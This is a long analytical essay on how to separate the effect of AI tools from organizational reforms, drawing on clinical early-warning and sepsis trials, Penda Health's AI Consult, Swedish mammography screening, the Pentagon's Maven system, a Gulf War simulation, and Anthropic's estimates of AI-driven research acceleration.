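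A randomized trial of another sepsis flag has a much better comparison group. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review by Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), includes this single-center trial of 598 emergency patients. The treatment group had a machine-learning flag and automatic pharmacist notification. Patients in that group got antibiotics after 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 under standard care, and spent an average of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5.

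Because the trial was randomized, the package probably worked, but the trial can't show how much of the effect came from the flag and how much from the pharmacist. There is some reason to think the pharmacist mattered. The flag came from a widely used commercial model made by Epic. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (Azamfirei, Cehan and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an outside test on 38,455 hospital stays, the model detected only 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct. The model may have worked better at the trial hospital, but a mediocre model can also be useful if its alerts go to someone who will act on them.

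Kaiser Permanente, a US health system, combined AI with a larger reform at 19 hospitals, where remote nurses reviewed the scores of a model that predicts patient deterioration. Taj and colleagues report that 30-day mortality after an alert was 16% lower than at hospitals that had not yet adopted the system. This comparison does not separate the model's effect from that of the nurses' reviews.

| Study | What the hospital introduced | Comparison | Result |
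|---|---|---|---|
| Silva and colleagues | Response team and simple score | Before and after | Mortality 6.5% against 7.8% |
| Park and colleagues | AI score, no added staff | Alerts acted on and not acted on | Cardiac arrest 1.1% against 2.1% |
| Boussina and colleagues | AI alert, training and feedback | Observed and forecast | Sepsis mortality 9.5% against 11.4% |
| Sepsis flag trial | AI flag and pharmacist notification | Randomized | Antibiotics after 2.3 hours against 3.0 |
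| Kaiser Permanente | AI score and remote nurses | Hospitals still waiting for the system | 30-day mortality 16% lower |

The San Diego hospital reports a fall of 1.9 percentage points and the Brazilian hospital one of 1.3, but both falls are 17% in relative terms. Subtracting the Brazilian fall from San Diego's would therefore credit AI with 0.6 percentage points in absolute terms but no effect in relative terms.

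Neither answer means much, because the Brazilian figure covers everyone on two wards, many of them surgical patients, while San Diego's covers people with sepsis in an emergency department. The hospitals' starting points also differed, since San Diego already had a standard set of sepsis treatments and the Brazilian wards had no electronic monitoring. Subtraction would work only if the same response team would have helped the San Diego hospitals exactly as much as it helped the Brazilian one, and there is no evidence for that.

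Times to antibiotics are also hard to compare. The Saudi protocol cut the time by 72 minutes and the sepsis flag cut it by 42, but the Saudi time was measured from when staff recognized severe sepsis. An AI that helped them recognize it two hours sooner might not change that measure.

### Prompt and slow responders

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) is a machine-learning sepsis alert that asks a clinician to confirm or dismiss it. In a study of 6,877 sepsis patients at five hospitals, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, after adjustment for differences between patients. Azamfirei and colleagues report a confidence interval of 1.7 to 5.1 points.

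As at Inha, every patient in the comparison had an alert. The groups differed in how fast staff responded, and fast responses may coincide with other conditions that improve survival. Suppose 1,000 patients fall ill on calm shifts, where 10% die, and 1,000 on crowded shifts, where 18% die, and the alert has no effect on anyone. Staff confirm 80% of alerts promptly on calm shifts and 40% on crowded ones. Then 152 of the 1,200 patients with a prompt response die (12.7%), as do 128 of the other 800 (16%). The alert appears to lower mortality by 3.3 points even though it has no effect.

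Adjustment would remove this error only if the researchers had recorded how crowded each shift was. Doctors may also respond fastest to the patients who look worst, which would create the opposite bias and make prompt responses look less useful than they are.

There are signs of both at Inha. Patients whose alerts got a response had slightly worse vital signs at the time of the alert. But many of the other alerts came when the rapid-response team, which worked weekdays from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m., was off duty. Also, a patient whose heart stops an hour after the alert has had little time to receive a response and may count against the slow group for that reason alone. There were only 46 cardiac arrests in total, so a few such cases would affect the comparison.

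Taj and colleagues considered combining the TREWS and San Diego mortality estimates but decided against it. The TREWS estimate is for patients whose clinicians responded promptly, while the San Diego estimate is for a whole department after a launch, so an average of the two would not be the effect of anything a hospital could do.

### Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, avoided this problem by assigning its tool, AI Consult, at random. The tool reads the clinician's notes during a visit and looks for mistakes. It shows a green tick if it finds none, a yellow bell for moderate concerns, and a red pop-up for serious ones. The clinician must acknowledge a red pop-up but may overrule it. AI Consult ran on GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, with instructions covering Kenyan guidelines and local diseases.

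In early 2025 Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 57 clinicians who had it with 49 who didn't. (The paper's headline total of 39,849 visits is probably an error. The tables add up to 39,579, and miswriting the AI group's 20,589 visits as 20,859 would explain the difference of 270.) A panel of 108 physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits from the written record, without knowing which clinicians had AI.

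During the rollout's induction period in February, clinicians had initial training and then mostly used the tool as they liked. Many ignored its red warnings. From March, Penda tried to change that by having respected colleagues coach clinicians at each clinic. Managers also tracked the share of visits that ended with a red warning unresolved, told each clinician with AI how their rate compared with others', and praised those who did well.

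In this main period, clinicians with AI made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The table shows the reductions in both periods, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Type of error | Induction period | Main period |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% (5 to 27) | 32% (22 to 41) |
| Choice of tests | 14% (3 to 24) | 10% (1 to 19) |
| Diagnosis | 6% (−6 to 17) | 16% (7 to 24) |
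| Treatment | 4% (−3 to 11) | 13% (7 to 18) |

Korom and colleagues interpret the larger effects in the main period as evidence for the value of coaching and tracking. They are quite likely right, but visits were not randomly assigned to the two periods. By March, clinicians had another month of practice. In February, Penda had also repaired the software, which was responding slowly under heavy use and not always showing red alerts. Penda also rewrote the tool's instructions so that the tool stopped asking for information the clinics don't collect. Any of these changes could have increased the effect without coaching.

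The difference between the periods is also less certain than it looks. By a rough calculation from the published intervals, it is about 2.0 standard errors for history-taking, 1.8 for treatment and 1.3 for diagnosis. For the choice of tests, the estimated effect was slightly smaller in the later period.

The evidence that clinicians changed their behavior is stronger. At first, 35 to 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red warning. Penda could calculate this for clinicians without AI because the tool ran invisibly on their visits. The rate later fell to 20% among clinicians with AI and stayed near 40% among those without it. But the rate measures agreement with the tool, and managers were grading clinicians on it. Some may have learned what to write to make a warning go away.

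Even within the main period, the 16% and 13% effects from the randomized comparison reflect both the tool and its support program, because only clinicians with AI received the coaching and personal scores. No group received equally intensive coaching without AI. Penda's history suggests that such coaching could have had some effect. In 2019 and 2020, Penda introduced simple rule-based reminders alongside other quality work, and adherence to guidelines rose from 40% to over 90% within a year. That was a before-and-after comparison covering a narrow set of common conditions.

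Visits also took longer with AI, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. If clinicians' time were the only constraint, a clinic could see about a fifth fewer patients a day. The extra time is a mediator, so its effect on errors counts as part of the tool's effect. Still, a manager would want to know how many errors clinicians would avoid with three more minutes and no AI. Korom and colleagues found fewer treatment errors with AI among visits of equal length, which suggests that time isn't the whole explanation. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a 16-minute visit without AI probably involves a more complicated case than a 16-minute visit with it.

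The raters saw only what clinicians wrote down, and clinicians with AI wrote longer notes. Some of the improvement in history-taking may therefore reflect better record-keeping rather than better questions to patients. OpenAI, which sells the underlying model, funded the study, chose the raters and helped with the analysis. Because the raters did not know which clinicians had AI, OpenAI's involvement probably had little effect on the main comparison.

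When staff telephoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference could easily be due to chance, and fewer than 40% of patients answered. Patients' reports of how they feel are also a flawed measure of good care. Patients given inappropriate medicines were less likely than those given only appropriate ones to seek help elsewhere, perhaps because they got the prescription they wanted.

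Two deaths during the study show how a prediction can fail to affect a patient's care. A young adult with chest pain saw a clinician without AI, so nobody could see the several red warnings from the invisible copy of the tool. An infant with low oxygen saw a clinician with AI early in the induction period. The tool recommended oxygen, but it is unclear whether the clinician saw the warning. Reviewers judged both deaths potentially preventable.

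### Trials with patient outcomes

By July 2025, Penda was running a randomized trial with PATH, a global health organization, to measure effects on patients, according to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025).

Such trials are still rare. Taj and colleagues searched for studies published by the end of May 2026 in which clinicians used AI on live cases in adult general medicine. They found nine, six of them randomized. Care processes improved fairly consistently. For example, clinicians gave antibiotics sooner and newly diagnosed more patients with weak hearts. Four studies reported lower mortality, but three of those were not randomized. In the only randomized trial designed around mortality, the benefit was concentrated among patients whom the algorithm had rated high-risk. One would expect a warning to help these patients, but this is a subgroup result.

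Because direct evidence is scarce, analysts borrow figures from other studies, which can be studies of organizational changes rather than AI. In *Value of AI in Critical Care Using Real-World Evidence*, Lee, Won and colleagues (2026) estimated whether a model that predicts deaths in intensive care would be worth its cost in South Korea. They assumed that a correct alert lowers a patient's risk of death by 15%, a figure taken from studies of staffing units with intensive-care specialists and of monitoring patients remotely. The model identifies 55% of patients who are going to die, so they estimated that it would reduce deaths by 0.55 × 15%, or about 8%.

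On these assumptions, AI costs about $6,200 for each year of healthy life gained, well under the threshold Lee and colleagues use for South Korea. They say this is not direct evidence that the system saves lives. A more specific problem is that they attribute the benefit of extra specialists to the software, so a hospital that buys the software and hires nobody may benefit much less.

### Designs that separate the parts

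van der Vegt, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence*, examined how hospitals had introduced models that predict deterioration. They assessed the studies that reported mortality for bias and found that none had controlled for the training, new workflows and new care protocols that came with the model. Several designs could do so.

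In a **silent trial**, the model runs on live patients' data, but nobody sees its output. Hospitals mostly use silent trials to check accuracy, which tends to drop outside the laboratory. In all four cases where van der Vegt and colleagues could compare a silent trial with an earlier test on old records, at least one measure of performance was worse in the silent trial. A model at Duke University ranked a patient who deteriorated above one who didn't 81% of the time on old records, but 75% of the time in the silent trial.

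Silent running can also provide the comparison group that the TREWS and Inha studies lacked. If a hospital shows alerts for a random half of patients and hides them for the rest, researchers can compare all the patients who triggered an alert in each group, whether or not staff responded. They should use only the first alert in each stay, since later alerts depend on how staff responded to the first. Even the mix of patients who trigger a first alert can change if the same clinicians keep using the tool. At Penda, the share of visits that started with a red warning fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with AI, apparently because they had learned to avoid common mistakes. By the end, the visits with warnings in the two groups were no longer alike.

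A hospital can also use a silent period to measure the effect of its reform. It trains the staff and sets up the response team while the model's output is still hidden, waits a few months, and then turns the alerts on. Any change after the training is due to the reform, and any further change after the alerts start is due to the AI, provided nothing else affects the results in the meantime. San Diego had everything it needed to do this, but its analysis treated the launch as a single event.

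Another comparison uses the same workflow in two groups of wards, with the same team, training and instructions. Only the trigger for calling the team differs. An AI model triggers the call in one group, and a simple score, like the one used in Ribeirão Preto, triggers it in the other. The difference in results is the AI effect under reform.

The AI and the simple score should trigger about the same number of alerts, or the comparison will partly measure workload. Inha's researchers set the AI's threshold to catch about as many patients as a standard score would, and earlier studies had found that it did so with fewer alerts. Fewer alerts are an advantage of the model, but a trial should report this separately from any gain in picking the right patients. The simple score also has to be reasonable, since almost any model will look good compared with a trigger that staff have learned to ignore.

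In a **stepped-wedge rollout**, hospitals get the system at different times, in random order, until all of them have it. Kaiser Permanente's rollout followed this design, except that the order wasn't random. Park and colleagues report that a randomized stepped-wedge trial of the cardiac-arrest model is under way at several hospitals.

If training and alerts start on the same day, this design measures only their combined effect. Adding an intermediate step would separate their effects, as in this hypothetical schedule.

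| | Months 1–3 | Months 4–6 | Months 7–9 | Months 10–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | Usual care | Team and simple score | Team and AI | Team and AI |
| Hospital B | Usual care | Usual care | Team and simple score | Team and AI |
| Hospital C | Usual care | Usual care | Usual care | Team and simple score |

In months 7 to 9, the three hospitals are in three different conditions during the same season. A real trial would need many more hospitals, because with only three, any difference between conditions could just reflect differences between the hospitals. Every team has also had some practice before it gets the AI, so some hospitals should keep the simple score for longer to show how much teams improve by themselves. Also, no hospital uses the AI without the team.

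**Factorial trials.** To test all four combinations, researchers would randomly assign wards to a model or a simple score, and separately to a response team or usual care. They would have to randomize wards rather than patients, because nurses trained for the response team would also use that training on patients assigned to usual care.

The main obstacle is the number of patients required. Detecting a fall in mortality from 10% to 8% takes roughly 6,400 patients, before accounting for the fact that patients on the same ward tend to be similar. Detecting an interaction of the same 2 points takes about four times as many. San Diego's two emergency departments saw 6,217 sepsis patients in 28 months, so they would need nearly ten years to detect that interaction. Measures such as time to antibiotics need far fewer patients, but they cover only part of the chain leading to patient outcomes.

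### A new way of reading mammograms

Separating AI's contribution from organizational change isn't always useful. In Sweden's breast-screening program, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this procedure or to one in which AI software scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the high-risk images. One radiologist read examinations scoring 9 or below, and two read those scoring 10.

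Veronica Hernström, Kristina Lång and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 that the new procedure found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 under the standard one, with 44% fewer readings. Finding more cancers is not necessarily a benefit, since some would never have caused harm. A follow-up in *The Lancet* in 2026 therefore counted cancers found between screening rounds, which screening has often missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. This met the trial's aim of showing that the new procedure was no worse on this measure, but the difference is too small to show that it was better.

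The intervention here is the changed reading procedure, which can't exist without the AI because the AI's score determines which examinations get a second reader. This procedure could be compared with one that uses a simpler rule, such as assigning a second reader only for women with dense breasts, but no screening program is asking for that comparison.

The trial doesn't show which part of the procedure led to the extra cancers being found. The marks may have drawn radiologists' attention to things they would have overlooked, or the radiologists may have looked harder at an image once they knew it had scored 10. Having one reader instead of two presumably didn't help find the extra cancers and may have caused a few to be missed. A program with plenty of radiologists might therefore do better by keeping two readers for everyone and adding the marks. Testing this would require a third group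 of women whose mammograms had both two readers and the marks.

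## Military case reports and exercises

Armies rarely run randomized trials like the Swedish one. Most public evidence on military AI comes from case reports, exercises and officials' remarks, and much of it concerns the Maven Smart System.

### What Maven consists of

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to analyze drone video with AI. The Maven Smart System came later, with the data company Palantir as its main software contractor. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the London defense think tank RUSI, describes the system as a platform that combines many data sources on one screen and hosts tools, many of which use AI. CSIS describes the system's components in more detail.

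- Image recognition. Vision models draw a yellow box around possible targets in satellite or drone footage, and people check them.
- Merged data feeds. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024.
- A shared map. Users see friendly forces and possible targets in one place.
- Digital approval steps. A user picks a target, compares the available weapons by time, distance and fuel, and orders the strike. The Pentagon's chief AI officer said this used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.
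- Language models. More recently, Anthropic's Claude has let users ask questions in ordinary language. Such models can also look for patterns across thousands of detections.

Only the first and last of these are AI, along with an algorithm that ranks the weapons. Merging the feeds also requires an organizational change, because the owners of the data have to share it.

Maven's history lets us examine some of these parts separately, though only roughly. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reviews Katrina Manson's book on the project. In 2011, years before Maven, the Marine officer Drew Cukor helped bring Palantir's data platform to US forces in Afghanistan. The platform had 250 users within eight weeks, and its combined records showed that US forces had raided one location at least 20 times.

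Cukor later became Maven's first director, and in 2017 his team did roughly the opposite. It sent vision algorithms to special operators in Somalia, who found them useless and disconnected them. The operators later got some value from the algorithms with a contractor's help. The algorithms once detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed, but more than half of their detections were wrong.

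Afghanistan and Somalia are poor fits for the reform-only and AI-only cells because the wars and tasks were different, nobody measured the results in the same way, and the 2017 algorithms were much worse than later ones. The history still suggests that the data platform was worth having without Maven's AI.

### Twenty people and two thousand

The claim that about 20 people matched the 2,000-person targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war goes back to one paragraph in Probasco's report, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published in August 2024. She cites no source for either number. Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one development exercise. The 18th Airborne Corps also shared data from the system, so the comparison may rest on records that CSET didn't publish.

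Probasco does not specify what "performance" the small cell matched, which could be the number of targets, the time per target, the share of correct targets, or some mixture. The two headcounts may also cover different kinds of people. She writes that the 2003 cell "benefitted from" more than 2,000 staff, which might include people who supported it from elsewhere. The 20 apparently leave out the software engineers who worked alongside the soldiers. If the new system needed, say, 60 engineers and data specialists to keep it running, the staffing ratio would fall from 100:1 to 25:1, still a large saving.

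Much else differed between the two cells besides the AI:

- The corps had satellite images and a digital approval chain.
- Developers and soldiers improved the system in 90-day cycles timed to match regular exercises.
- The corps specializes in deploying at short notice, and Probasco considers it close to ideal for such an experiment.
- The corps was firing at practice targets in an exercise, while the 2003 cell was fighting a war.
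- Computers, networks, satellites and weapons had improved for two decades.

Commanders used the development cycles to change the unit's way of working and its software at the same time, which makes it particularly hard to divide the credit between them. The corps' first test of Maven, in August 2020, did not go especially well, according to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), but by 2022 the system was central to the corps' targeting. Even a complete set of scores from the exercises in between would not separate the effect of the software from that of the way of working, because both changed from one exercise to the next.

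Probasco's remark about an "organizational feat" refers to the work of getting at least 21 companies, several Pentagon offices and an army corps to build something together. It doesn't settle the matter either, because a system can be hard to build for organizational reasons and still owe most of its performance to algorithms.

She also chose the case because it was a success. She studied it in partnership with the corps and a Johns Hopkins laboratory that, according to Kraus, had earlier worked on a platform for Maven. This approach is a reasonable way to learn how a successful project was run, but it can't show how often similar projects fail.

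The claim has become more definite as it has been repeated. Probasco wrote in 2024 that the corps had "demonstrated an ability to match" the earlier cell. Two years later, she and Mikolic-Torreira wrote that 20 soldiers "accomplished targeting work that had required 2,000 personnel". They date the achievement to 2022, while CSIS places it in the exercises of 2023 and 2024. Both later publications take the figure from the 2024 report, so they don't add independent evidence.

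### Gathering data and analyzing it

Cukor has given a rough figure that helps to locate the gains. Before such systems existed, he said in a March 2026 interview that CSIS quotes, analysts spent about 97% of their time getting data together and 3% analyzing it. If gathering becomes g times faster and analysis becomes a times faster, the whole job speeds up by

1 / (0.97/g + 0.03/a)

Making analysis instant without changing gathering would make the whole process 1.03 times as fast (1/0.97), while making gathering instant without changing analysis would make it about 33 times as fast (1/0.03).

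Cukor was speaking loosely, and the 33-fold speedup from instant gathering depends heavily on the exact split. It would be 20-fold if gathering took 95% of the time and analysis 5%, and 100-fold if the split were 99% and 1%. Across that range, the speedup from instant analysis stays between 1.01 and 1.05 times. If Cukor is even roughly right, software that analyzed the images instantly would have saved almost no time in an office where people still had to collect them by hand.

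His split also doesn't fully account for the 20-person cell. Even if gathering took no time, a hundredfold saving in labor would require analysis to become at least three times faster. Analysis may have sped up that much, or the two cells may not have been doing the same work.

Some of the gathering may not have needed AI. Connecting databases, converting file formats and putting positions on a map require ordinary software and permission from whoever owns the data. Extracting facts from free-text reports or finding vehicles in video does require AI.

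Nobody has published a breakdown, so the figures here are invented for illustration. Out of every 100 hours of work, ordinary software removes 80 hours of gathering and AI removes another 12, leaving 8. The software alone makes the job 5 times faster (100/20), and AI alone makes it 1.14 times faster (100/88). AI added after the software makes the job 2.5 times faster (20/8). AI saves 12 hours in both cases, and its multiple is larger in the second only because the software has already cut the job to 20 hours.

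Time shares can also understate what AI does, because they count only work that people did. Drones in Iraq and Afghanistan sometimes filmed around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage. In 2022 an executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of its images. Unwatched footage takes none of an analyst's time, so it is counted in neither the 97% nor the 3%. An algorithm that searches this footage does new work that better filing could not replace.

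### Speed, volume and military effect

Later claims about Maven are larger but less well supported. CSIS, citing Manson's book, reports an anonymous official's claim that computer vision made targeting ten times faster and that language models made it five times faster again. The official was at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which ran part of Maven. The figures come with no description of the task, the baseline or the method.

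If the two multiples compound, targeting became 50 times faster. On Cukor's split, faster gathering alone could not produce that gain. The tenfold figure presumably compares Maven with the time before it, when analysts also lacked the merged feeds and the shared map, so some of the gain attributed to computer vision may have come from those. The fivefold figure is closer to a measure of AI's effect in a reformed organization, since the platform was already in place when the language models arrived. Neither figure applies to a headquarters that still works with separate systems.

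The count of more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war measures volume and is a poor measure of how fast anyone found targets. CSIS also gives no source for the tenfold increase. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco explain that the standard cycle for planning air strikes takes 72 hours, so aircraft on the first day would mostly have been flying missions that staff had planned before the war began. Maven may well have helped to build the target list, but the count can't show how quickly. A more useful number would be how many targets the US discovered during the war and struck within a day or two.

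The same cycle shows that making one step much faster can have little effect on the total time. Producing the daily order that assigns aircraft to missions takes about six hours. If AI did it in seconds, the cycle would still take about 66 hours.

Speed and volume don't measure whether the targets were correct. Suppose a staff used to approve 100 targets a day, 95 of them correct, and now approves 1,000, 800 of them correct. It finds more than eight times as many real targets but makes 40 times as many mistakes. Army leaders hope for 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target, which would leave a cell of 20 people with 72 seconds of one person's time per decision. One officer described to Manson how he agreed with the algorithm's conclusions: "Accept. Accept. Accept." The algorithm might have been excellent or the officer inattentive, and the count of approvals would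 be the same either way.

Military effect is further removed from the AI because it also depends on weapons and ammunition. After Russia's 2022 invasion, the corps used Maven to pass the locations of possible targets to Ukraine, 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest. Kraus notes that the targets became easier to strike once the US had supplied guided rocket launchers, so some of the battlefield effect came from the rockets. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that artillery units with faster targeting will soon run out of ammunition unless resupply speeds up too.

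### Data as the main obstacle

Their two case studies of where similar systems could help next are ammunition resupply and the 72-hour air planning cycle. In both, they conclude that the main obstacle is access to data, not software development. Delivery companies such as UPS and FedEx already run software that solves comparable scheduling problems, but unlike the military, they have current information about their own vehicles, stock and staff in one place.

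For example, a planning system might find two available aircraft and two available pilots for a mission that needs a particular missile. Unless it also has the pilots' qualifications, someone has to ask the squadron. Individual units keep such details in slides and spreadsheets, often in their own formats. The Pentagon made better data sharing a formal goal in 2006. It has since made good progress with intelligence and the positions of its forces, but little with ammunition, trucks and crews.

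This finding fits Cukor's 97%, though it is a judgment about two proposed systems that nobody has built. It also gives reason to doubt that other offices can get "20 do the work of 2,000" improvements by adopting AI. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco define the systems they recommend by six functions, including taking in data, sharing it and connecting to older systems, so a good part of any gain might come from a shared database. They write that faster processes rarely improve operations much unless the military also changes who decides, who checks and who oversees.

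### Re-running a tank battle

*Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle, 1996) used simulation to try to separate the effects of technology and skill in the 1991 Gulf War. A US-led coalition of 795,000 troops defeated a large Iraqi army and lost 240 people, a far lower loss rate than in even very one-sided earlier wars. Biddle argued that advanced weapons and Iraqi incompetence together produced this low rate, while some analysts credited the weapons and others the incompetence.

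Biddle's main evidence was the Battle of 73 Easting, in which a US cavalry force destroyed an Iraqi brigade during a sandstorm and lost one vehicle to enemy fire. Researchers had surveyed the battlefield and interviewed participants to reconstruct the fight minute by minute. Biddle used an Army combat simulation to rerun the battle with some factors changed.

He varied two Iraqi errors and two American advantages. The Iraqis had parked their tanks behind piles of loose sand instead of digging them in, and their forward posts had failed to warn of the attack. The Americans had thermal sights that let gunners see through the sandstorm, and they controlled the air, so Iraqi crews had learned to shelter away from their vehicles. The US force had 68 armored vehicles.

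| US technology | Iraqi errors | US vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Both | 2 |
| Full | Poor positions only | about 2 |
| Full | No warning only | 5 |
| Full | Neither | almost 50 |
| No thermal sights | Both | 16 |
| No thermal sights | Poor positions only | 39 |
| No thermal sights or control of the air | Both | 40 |
| Full, but US units arrive strung out | Both | more than 25 |

The attacker's losses stayed low only when it had advanced technology and the defense made the two errors. In the last row, a straggling US formation with every technical advantage lost more than ten times as many vehicles. This case is the closest to an organization that buys new equipment and works badly with it.

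Biddle describes no run that combines the older technology with an error-free defense, so one of the four main cells is empty. If better technology never raises losses, the missing figure lies between about 50 and 68. The technology saved 38 vehicles against the error-prone defense and, under that assumption, at most about 18 against the error-free one. This supports Biddle's claim that technology was worth more when the enemy made mistakes.

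A smaller comparison covers all four combinations of thermal sights and Iraqi warning, and gives the opposite result. With poor Iraqi positions in every case, thermal sights saved about 37 vehicles when the Iraqis had warning and only 14 when they had none. A surprised enemy was easier to beat even without good sights, so sights and surprise partly substituted for each other. Whether technology and skill are complements seems to depend on the particular technology and skill.

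Biddle summarizes his critics' alternative explanations in his *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997). Daryl Press argued that either technology or skill alone would have been enough. Thomas Keaney gave more weight to air power, while Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts emphasized the coalition's better awareness of the situation.

Press cited a battle at Burqan, where US Marines with older equipment repelled an Iraqi attack without loss, and another at Wadi al-Batin, where he thought the armor of American tanks had made skill unnecessary. Biddle replied that the Marines at Burqan were mostly defending, which is easier than attacking prepared positions. He calculated that at least 76 Iraqi tanks at Wadi al-Batin had scored between 4 and 11 hits at very short range, so the battle didn't test technology against a skilled enemy. These replies answer the two examples well, but they don't establish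 that the simulation is right.

The simulation's results warrant caution. The Army's own runs found that better Iraqi positions had a smaller effect, because those runs assumed shallower digging in. The simulation also gave Iraqi crews American-level skill in everything except the errors Biddle introduced, so the "error-free" case represents far more than real Iraqi crews with two mistakes fixed. Its base case closely matched the real battle, with two losses against one, but this checks only one of the simulated conditions, and the results for the others depend on the program's rules. Rules about what a gunner can see through sand rest on physics and test firings, but nobody has comparable rules for how a tired analyst responds to a yellow box.

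### An exercise with four cells

Exercises use real people instead of those rules. At the Army's training center in the Mojave Desert, US units with modern tanks regularly fight a resident force that plays an enemy with older ones, and the resident force almost always wins. This is good evidence that better tanks don't guarantee victory over a skilled opponent, although the resident force presumably also knows the ground better.

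A similar exercise could test Maven. The AI can be separated from the rest of the system, since Probasco reports that soldiers deliberately disabled algorithms when they noticed accuracy falling. Records from those periods would be a poor substitute for a test, because the soldiers switched the algorithms off just when they were least useful. A planned exercise would need these four conditions:

| | Old data systems and procedures | Reformed data systems and procedures |
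|---|---|---|
| No AI | Separate systems, manual approval | Maven's feeds, map and approval steps, with AI off |
| AI | Detections and language models added to the separate systems | Full Maven |

The army would have to randomly assign comparable teams to the conditions and give each team time to practice. Otherwise people who had used Maven for years would do badly on the old systems from lack of practice, like METR's developers without AI. All teams should have the same weapons and satellite coverage, unless satellite access counts as part of the reform, in which case only the reformed teams should get it. The headcount should include the engineers who keep each system running.

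In an exercise, unlike in war, the organizers know where the real targets, decoys and civilians are. They can therefore record how many targets each team found, missed and wrongly approved, and how long each decision took. The opposing side should be free to hide, move and learn what fools the algorithms, because a real enemy would do the same.

Such a test need not be expensive, since the corps' exercises already begin with simulations before any unit fires live rounds. If the results of similar teams have a standard deviation of 30% of the average, detecting an interaction as large as the average would take a total of about 12 runs, and detecting one that is 20% of the average would take about 280. A small exercise could therefore confirm Maven's effects if they are nearly as large as its supporters believe.

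## AI developers' measurements of their own speed-up

AI companies use AI to develop more AI, and one of Anthropic's safety rules depends on how much of the resulting speed-up the AI caused. The company is worried about a feedback loop in which each model helps its staff build the next one sooner. Under its policy, a model crosses the threshold for automated research if it can either replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost or dramatically accelerate AI progress, for instance by doubling the pace.

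Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) specifies that this second test concerns AI-attributable acceleration, the part of a speed-up that is due to AI systems. Headcount, tooling and computing power also affect a lab's overall pace, so Anthropic can't tell from the pace alone whether it has crossed the threshold. Unlike a speed-up from hiring, one from AI may compound, because the lab gets a better AI sooner, which may raise the pace again.

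### A bend in the capability curve

Anthropic first checks whether progress has sped up at all. It uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research institute Epoch AI developed to combine many benchmarks into one score. The index relies on item response theory, a method from exam design that puts models and benchmarks on the same scale. In a common version,

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

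where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Models needn't all take the same tests, so Anthropic could combine about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

Anthropic then plots its models' scores against time, keeps only those that set a new record, and fits two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. The slope ratio is the later line's slope divided by the earlier line's. Anthropic tried a breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3.

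The range is wide because few models come after the breakpoint. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for Mythos Preview, which makes its score uncertain.

A single discovery can look like a lasting acceleration in such a fit. Suppose the index normally rises 10 points a year, and a discovery adds a one-off 10 points to a model released six months after the last one. The index has risen 15 points in half a year, so the slope ratio is 3. If progress returns to normal and another model comes out a year later, the total rise is 25 points in a year and a half, and the ratio drops to about 1.7.

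Anthropic uses the index mainly to rule out acceleration, reasoning that if overall progress hasn't sped up, AI hasn't sped it up. This is usually sensible, but it can fail if something else is slowing progress. If AI raised the pace by half while harder problems and scarcer chips cut it by a third, the index would show no acceleration.

### Anthropic's case against a doubling

The line did bend, so Anthropic had to explain why it didn't think AI had doubled the pace. It gave four reasons, some much stronger than others.

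Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify and concluded that they hadn't had significant help from the AI models of the time. This is the most direct evidence, but Anthropic considers the details too sensitive to publish. Interviews are also better at establishing who had an idea than how long it would have taken to test without AI. Still, the interviews are more believable because METR staff who later examined Anthropic's internal data also thought that factors other than AI had played a larger role in late 2025 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

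Anthropic also pointed out that Mythos Preview could not have caused the bend, because staff had only earlier models to work with while building it. This means that the index can't measure Mythos Preview's contribution, but it isn't evidence that the contribution is small. If weaker models had already sped up research a lot, a stronger model would probably speed it up more.

The argument about staff productivity is the most important because it concerns Mythos Preview itself. Technical staff estimated that the model made them about 4 times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic replied that progress also depends on computing power for testing ideas, so a fourfold productivity gain less than doubles progress. It estimated, without publishing the calculation, that doubling progress would require a productivity gain about ten times larger, or roughly 40-fold.

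Anthropic employees made several early claims that Mythos Preview had independently delivered a major research contribution, but when Anthropic investigated, the contributions turned out to be smaller than claimed. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a human had specified. That is good evidence against autonomous discovery, but reliable execution can still save a researcher weeks. Anthropic also acknowledges that it followed up only on positive claims, so it would have missed contributions that nobody noticed.

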